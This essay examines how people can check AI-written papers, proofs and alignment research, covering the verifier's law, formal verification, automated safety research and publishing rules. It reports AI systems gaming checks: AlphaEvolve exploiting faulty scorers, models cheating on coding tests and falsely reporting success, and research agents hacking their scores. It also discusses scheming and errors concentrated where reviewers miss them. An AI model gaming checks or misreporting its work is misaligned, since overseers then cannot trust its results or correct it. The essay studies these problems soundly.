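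There is less evidence about AI-written papers. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers, written entirely by its AI Scientist system, to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. The organisers had agreed to this, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-written. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned. Sakana's staff later found mistakes in the papers, including one that credited a well-known type of neural network to the wrong author. Three workshop papers are too few to estimate how many errors reviewers miss, but they show that an AI-written paper can pass review with errors in it.

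AI reviewers can do badly too. In *BadScientist* (2025), Fengqing Jiang and colleagues had an AI system write papers about experiments nobody had run, then asked several language models to review them. The reviewers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity but still scored it high enough for acceptance. Newer models may do better, but they still can't tell from the text alone whether someone ran the experiment.

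Reviewers can also check an AI system's claims one at a time. Air Street Press' *Can AI discover new science?* reports such a test of Kosmos, which analyses data and literature and writes research reports. Independent reviewers with PhD-level training judged 79.4% of its claims to be supported by the evidence. The figure was 85.5% for claims drawn from data, but only around 60% for hypotheses that combined ideas from different fields, and these hypotheses are the most likely to be new. If a conclusion depends on five claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only about a third.

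In one report, Kosmos proposed a mechanism linking an enzyme to how tumours cope with chemical stress. The reviewers agreed that many of its individual claims were coherent and supported by the literature, but disagreed about whether the mechanism as a whole was new.

Referees will have more of this work to do. Nee and colleagues counted 230,322 new papers on arXiv in all fields between January and August 2026, 27% more than in the same months of 2025. If the number of referees doesn't grow as quickly, each will have to spend more time reviewing or less time on each paper.

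## What follows for the oversight of systems whose discoveries people cannot audit?

AI companies use checks to train their models as well as to judge finished results. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. The AI researcher Jason Wei argued in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this the *verifier's law* and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

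Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable for training: people agree on what a good solution is, a checker can judge a solution within seconds, it can judge many at the same time, its verdict closely tracks the solution's quality, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side 1 meets all five. Designing a new diet meets few of them, since anyone can propose one in a sentence but testing its benefits takes years.

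The time and money needed for each check limit how much a model can practise. According to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026), an automatic check can take milliseconds and cost a fraction of a cent, so developers can afford millions of attempts. A million checks at a tenth of a cent each cost $1,000, but if each check took a day and a half of expert time, as in First Proof, a million would take about 4,000 years.

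Wei's "law" is better described as a rule of thumb, because he gives no unit for verifiability, and whenever AI fails at an easily checked task, one can say the task wasn't solvable. It is still useful, because it implies that progress should be fastest where results are easy to check, and that training will reward whatever passes the check, whether or not it is right.

### Did progress in 2026 follow cheap checks?

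Many of the year's results fit the first prediction. The new factorizations and elliptic curves came with certificates, and so did a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that if a map uses polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, and a determinant calculated from its derivatives is a nonzero constant, then another polynomial map can undo it. A map that meets this condition but sends two different points to the same place would refute the conjecture. Alpöge announced the counterexample, found with a language model's help, in July 2026. Porto (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, reports that a computer can check it in seconds and that people formalised it within hours.

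In May 2026, Ju and Dong wrote in *AI for Mathematics* that FunSearch and AlphaEvolve had succeeded mainly at constructing objects that a program could score. By November, other AI systems had gone well beyond constructions and proved the Riemann hypothesis and the separation of VP from VNP. But both proofs came with Lean code, so a computer could still check them with little computation.

Other results fit this pattern less well. The unit distance disproof and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed human readers, and more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code. Models may learn skills on easily checked problems and apply them elsewhere, or AI reviewers may provide a quick but imperfect check during training. Easy checking also doesn't guarantee that a problem will be solved. A Lean proof of the Hodge conjecture would be as mechanical to check as one of the Riemann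 hypothesis, yet the conjecture remains open. Lean also fails Wei's fifth condition, because it accepts or rejects proofs without ranking them. Wei suggests averaging the verdicts over many examples, but if every attempt fails, the average is zero and doesn't show which attempt came closest.

Programming shows a similar pattern. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-written software, concludes that AI systems' performance depends more on whether the work can be verified than on how difficult it is. The systems do well when they can run tests or reproduce a crash. There is less evidence that they do well at tasks such as writing accurate documentation, where a bad result can look fine. The review adds that benchmarks overstate what the systems can do because they mostly measure checkable work. The evidence for Wei's law has the same bias, since a good theory proposed by an AI system would not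 be counted as a success if nobody could evaluate it.

### Training can hide errors without any intent to deceive

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, warns that a model can game the check even on a verifiable task, as AlphaEvolve did when it exploited faulty scoring programs. Human reviewers can have the same effect on training as a faulty program. Suppose half of a model's flawed proofs contain a sign error and the other half an unjustified assumption. Reviewers catch 90% of the sign errors but only 10% of the assumptions, so they catch half of the flawed proofs. Of the flawed proofs they approve, 90% contain an unjustified assumption. If training gives the model's future flawed proofs the same mix of errors as the approved ones, reviewers will catch only 18% of those future flawed proofs.

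In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute call this effect *optimisation pressure*. They expect it to concentrate an AI system's errors among those that people are least likely to notice, even if the system has no plan to deceive anyone. Human researchers also learn what referees will accept, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval applies this pressure more strongly. They cite related problems in existing models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

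### Spot checks work better on honest authors

An honest author has no reason to hide mistakes, so reading part of an argument can reveal a lot about the rest. Suppose a checker reads 50 steps chosen at random from an argument of 1,000 and recognises every bad step it reads. If the argument contains 20 bad steps, the sample will include one on average, and at least one about 64% of the time. If more than 6% of the steps were bad, the sample would include at least one more than 95% of the time, so finding none suggests that the share of bad steps is lower than that.

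An author optimised to persuade may make only one mistake in a 1,000-step proof, at a step on which the conclusion depends. A random sample of 50 steps has a 5% chance of including that step, and the checker would have to read 950 steps to raise the chance to 95%. If the mistake is so plausible that the checker would miss it half the time, the chance of catching it in a sample of 50 falls to 2.5%.

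Random sampling would miss a single mistake by an honest author just as often. But an honest author who is careless enough to make a fatal mistake has usually made others that a checker can find. Training an AI for approval can remove the visible mistakes and leave the fatal one, so a clean sample is weaker evidence that the proof is correct. A proof assistant's kernel avoids this problem by checking all 1,000 steps, whoever wrote them. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) makes the same point by saying that a proof checker "cannot be flattered". The kernel can't check arguments that nobody can formalise.

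### Safety claims have no certificate

Much AI safety research consists of such arguments. AI companies have begun to use AI systems for this research, including work on *alignment*, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. One central claim this work has to support is that a model will behave well in new situations. This claim is universal, because it covers every situation the model might encounter, and empirical, because people can't settle it without observing what the model does.

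Tests can put an upper bound on how often a model is likely to fail, but only in situations like the ones tested. If a model behaves well in all of 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 1 in 1,000. At a rate just below that, a model that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail on almost 10,000 of them.

People can oversee some software better by defining exactly what they want from it. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes an AI system that checked a published proof that an algorithm protects privacy, found a flaw, and constructed a counterexample with three items. The definition of privacy was precise enough for a small example to refute the claim. A proof can also show that other algorithms meet that definition, but no one has an equally precise definition of "behaves well".

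The table applies Wei's conditions to three tasks.

| Condition | Finding points on an elliptic curve | Proving a fixed statement in Lean | Showing that a model will behave well |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what success is | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Checking is fast | Yes | Usually | No |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes | Yes | Only for substitutes such as benchmarks |
| The verdict tracks quality | Yes | Yes, if the statement is right | Uncertain |
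| The checker can rank solutions | Yes, by the number of independent points | No | Only by scores on substitutes |

### The case for automating safety research

People may still be able to judge this research more easily than they can do it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, many of which are wrong. The problem imitates people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on the true answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 75% scores 0.75.

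Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. The researchers say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to invent them.

This comparison favours the agents, which worked for 800 hours in total and could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. They also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, and the researchers had predicted none of these. The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on mathematics and programming tasks. One worked on both, and the other worked only on mathematics. A third trial tested one of the best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems and found no clear improvement.

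*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) added stronger safeguards. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small models. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results, and a separate program scored the trained model. The researchers also hid one test for each behaviour from the agents. The agents' leading methods outperformed the original model on all ten hidden tests, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

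The best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had submitted ideas for. But the researchers had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of the 1,601 runs for cheating. The true figure could be higher because some cheating may have gone undetected, and the monitor that approved the agents' code was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8.

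*Can we safely automate alignment research?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, explains why such results could matter beyond these tasks. Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research: work that improves a number, ordinary science that people can test by experiment or proof, and conceptual research that people can judge only by thinking about it. He is optimistic that people can evaluate a lot of alignment research because it resembles ordinary science. AI systems could do much of that work, including testing better ways to evaluate the conceptual part. His optimism depends on whether the systems are *scheming*, or secretly working against their overseers to gain power. If they are, people need much stricter checks, and the systems might also withhold good research.

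### The case against relying on it

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could make a dangerous model look safe even if no AI system is scheming. Someone has to decide what the experiments imply about a new model, and they call this a *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task*, meaning that it has no clear standard of success and people tend to misjudge it in systematic ways. AI systems may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model being tested could infer the test's purpose from the name.

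Combining results is also hard, because they can share an assumption. Suppose ten studies all find a model safe, and each would have had a 20% chance of finding this if the model were dangerous. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous model is about one in 10 million. But suppose they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would find any model safe if that theory were false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten would be wrong about a dangerous model is at least 10%. Debate and similar methods don't yet have a good way to combine evidence that is related like this.

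Science often corrects such mistakes over time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led physicists to abandon the idea. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that a company that wrongly concludes a powerful AI system is safe may release it and cause a catastrophe before anyone finds the mistake.

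The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wen's and Chen's experiments show that AI agents can do useful safety research when a score measures success, which Bowkis and colleagues don't deny. Anthropic itself calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging". The two sides disagree about how far higher scores support conclusions about more capable models. The hidden tests are encouraging, but the failed trial with Claude Sonnet 4 shows that a method can score very well but not transfer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer but the people using the methods can't. These experiments could show whether the methods help, though only for questions that some people can already judge.

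### What practical responses secure and what they cost

Where a claim can have a certificate, people can ask for one and ignore how the AI system found the result. For instance, a system that claims to have found a security flaw can supply a working attack. However, *Proof-Carrying Cognition* warns that checkable formats may exclude valid intuitions that are hard to formalise. Wei notes that people can make some tasks easier to check by preparing tests in advance, but the tests have to be good. Alperen Keles, whose writing Wei recommends, asks whether two people would ever write exactly the same tests for the same system.

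Separating the statement from the proof prevents an author from changing the claim to suit the argument. The people who formalised the Jacobian counterexample used a statement of the conjecture that had been registered beforehand. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which is based on more than 600 survey replies, recommends that AI companies supply the formal statement in a separate file so that Comparator can check the proof against it. People still have to read the definitions, which is quick for the Riemann hypothesis but slow for the Hodge conjecture.

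Using several independent checkers protects against a fault in any one of them. For a formal proof, running another kernel takes only computing time. For safety research, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) recommends that several teams try to break each result and receive at least as much credit as the people who found it. This is expensive, and the teams need to differ in their methods and assumptions, or they may all miss the same error.

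Authors can also use AI reviewers before they publish. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, reports using AI to look for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. The AI found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, but in only two of 137 (1.46%) from August and September. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits what Gehrunger's colleagues have told him about checking their drafts with AI. But if authors remove the errors that AI can find, an AI check will overstate how much the papers have improved.

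Experts can save time by checking only the definitions and assumptions and leaving the steps to a machine. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that some of this human work will remain even with perfect checks, because people must still decide what to ask for. If 30 hours of a 100-hour project involve new decisions about what the result should be, a perfect checker can't remove those 30 hours. But if only a machine checks the steps, nobody learns why the result is true, and the written argument may still contain errors.

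People can also wait to use a result until the checks are complete. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives thalidomide as an example of a discovery that people used too soon, because chemists could make the drug before biologists could verify its long-term effects. Waiting delays benefits as well as harm, so how long to wait should depend on which mistake would be worse. HAWK's designers were sensible to withdraw their scheme at once, even though part of the claim against it was an estimate, because wrongly abandoning a candidate standard does much less harm than wrongly relying on it. For the same reason, a claim that an AI system is safe needs stronger evidence than a claim that it is dangerous.

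### Should every AI-written proof be formalised?

The mathematician Emily Riehl has proposed that her field should not accept an AI-written proof until a proof assistant has checked it. Her proposal started a debate on the Lean forum when Buzzard (2025) posted one of her slides in *Discussion*. Riehl wanted to protect the literature from what she calls "vibe proving", and acknowledged that she was setting a higher standard for AI than for people. She argued that human proofs come with evidence beyond what is on the page, since their authors can often supply missing steps.

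The mathematician Timothy Chow replied that many proofs are neither entirely human nor entirely AI-written. He also warned that if admitting to AI use meant months of work with a proof assistant, many authors would lie. Jason Rute, another participant, had met a mathematician who got a key idea for his thesis from a language model but didn't want to say so. Tao suggested a compromise: authors could formalise only the most intricate part of a proof and justify the rest in the usual way. Formalisation has since become much easier, so for many papers it would now take less time than Chow assumed. But authors still have an incentive to hide AI use as long as the rule applies only to AI.

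Others think formalisation doesn't address the main problem. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, extend the argument they made with Perlis in 1979 and describe OpenAI's October release as "industrial pollution". They argue that mathematics relies on human attention to decide what is worth keeping, and that a flood of unread proofs uses up that attention. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Benjamin Collas calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematical work and human understanding its real product. András Juhász takes a middle position in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wants to preserve people's ability to understand mathematics, but sees no reason to keep problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

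DeMillo and Lipton are right that a certificate doesn't show which theorems deserve attention. But an unformalised proof takes more attention than a formalised one, because someone also has to check whether it is correct. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends that companies formalise proofs as far as possible, say clearly what they haven't formalised, and help pay for people to understand the results.

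### What publishers and arXiv require

Most existing rules concern disclosure and responsibility rather than formal verification. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, asks authors to disclose their use of AI and holds them solely responsible for correctness. It asks for formal verification only "when appropriate". The declaration isn't binding, though it notes that many journals and publishers already have guidelines on disclosure. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) calls for journals and conferences to make detailed disclosure mandatory.

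Editors have reason to want such rules. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the union's publishing committee, told Scientific American that AI can be very helpful but that its benefits are becoming small compared with "the huge mess around it".

ArXiv has gone further by punishing careless authors. The Next Web reports that Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for anyone who submits a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output. Invented references and leftover chatbot instructions count, according to CERN Courier (2026), but the evidence must be "incontrovertible". Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. ArXiv also requires first-time contributors to get an endorsement from an established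 author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes.

The ban is for carelessness, which is easier to prove than a mathematical error, so an author can be banned for an invented reference in a correct proof, while a polished but false proof may get through. A high standard of evidence protects honest authors, but it also means that the ban mainly affects people who didn't reread their papers.

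These rules assume that a human author can take responsibility for a paper, which is difficult when nobody understands the proof. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* recommends that companies put such results in repositories they don't control and report how many problems of similar difficulty their models failed to solve, which readers need to know to judge the successes. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026) proposes a public site where mathematicians can discuss, correct and eventually validate AI-written results. The site would separate these papers from ordinary submissions, but it would still need volunteers to read them, and the Erdős problems website already has too few.
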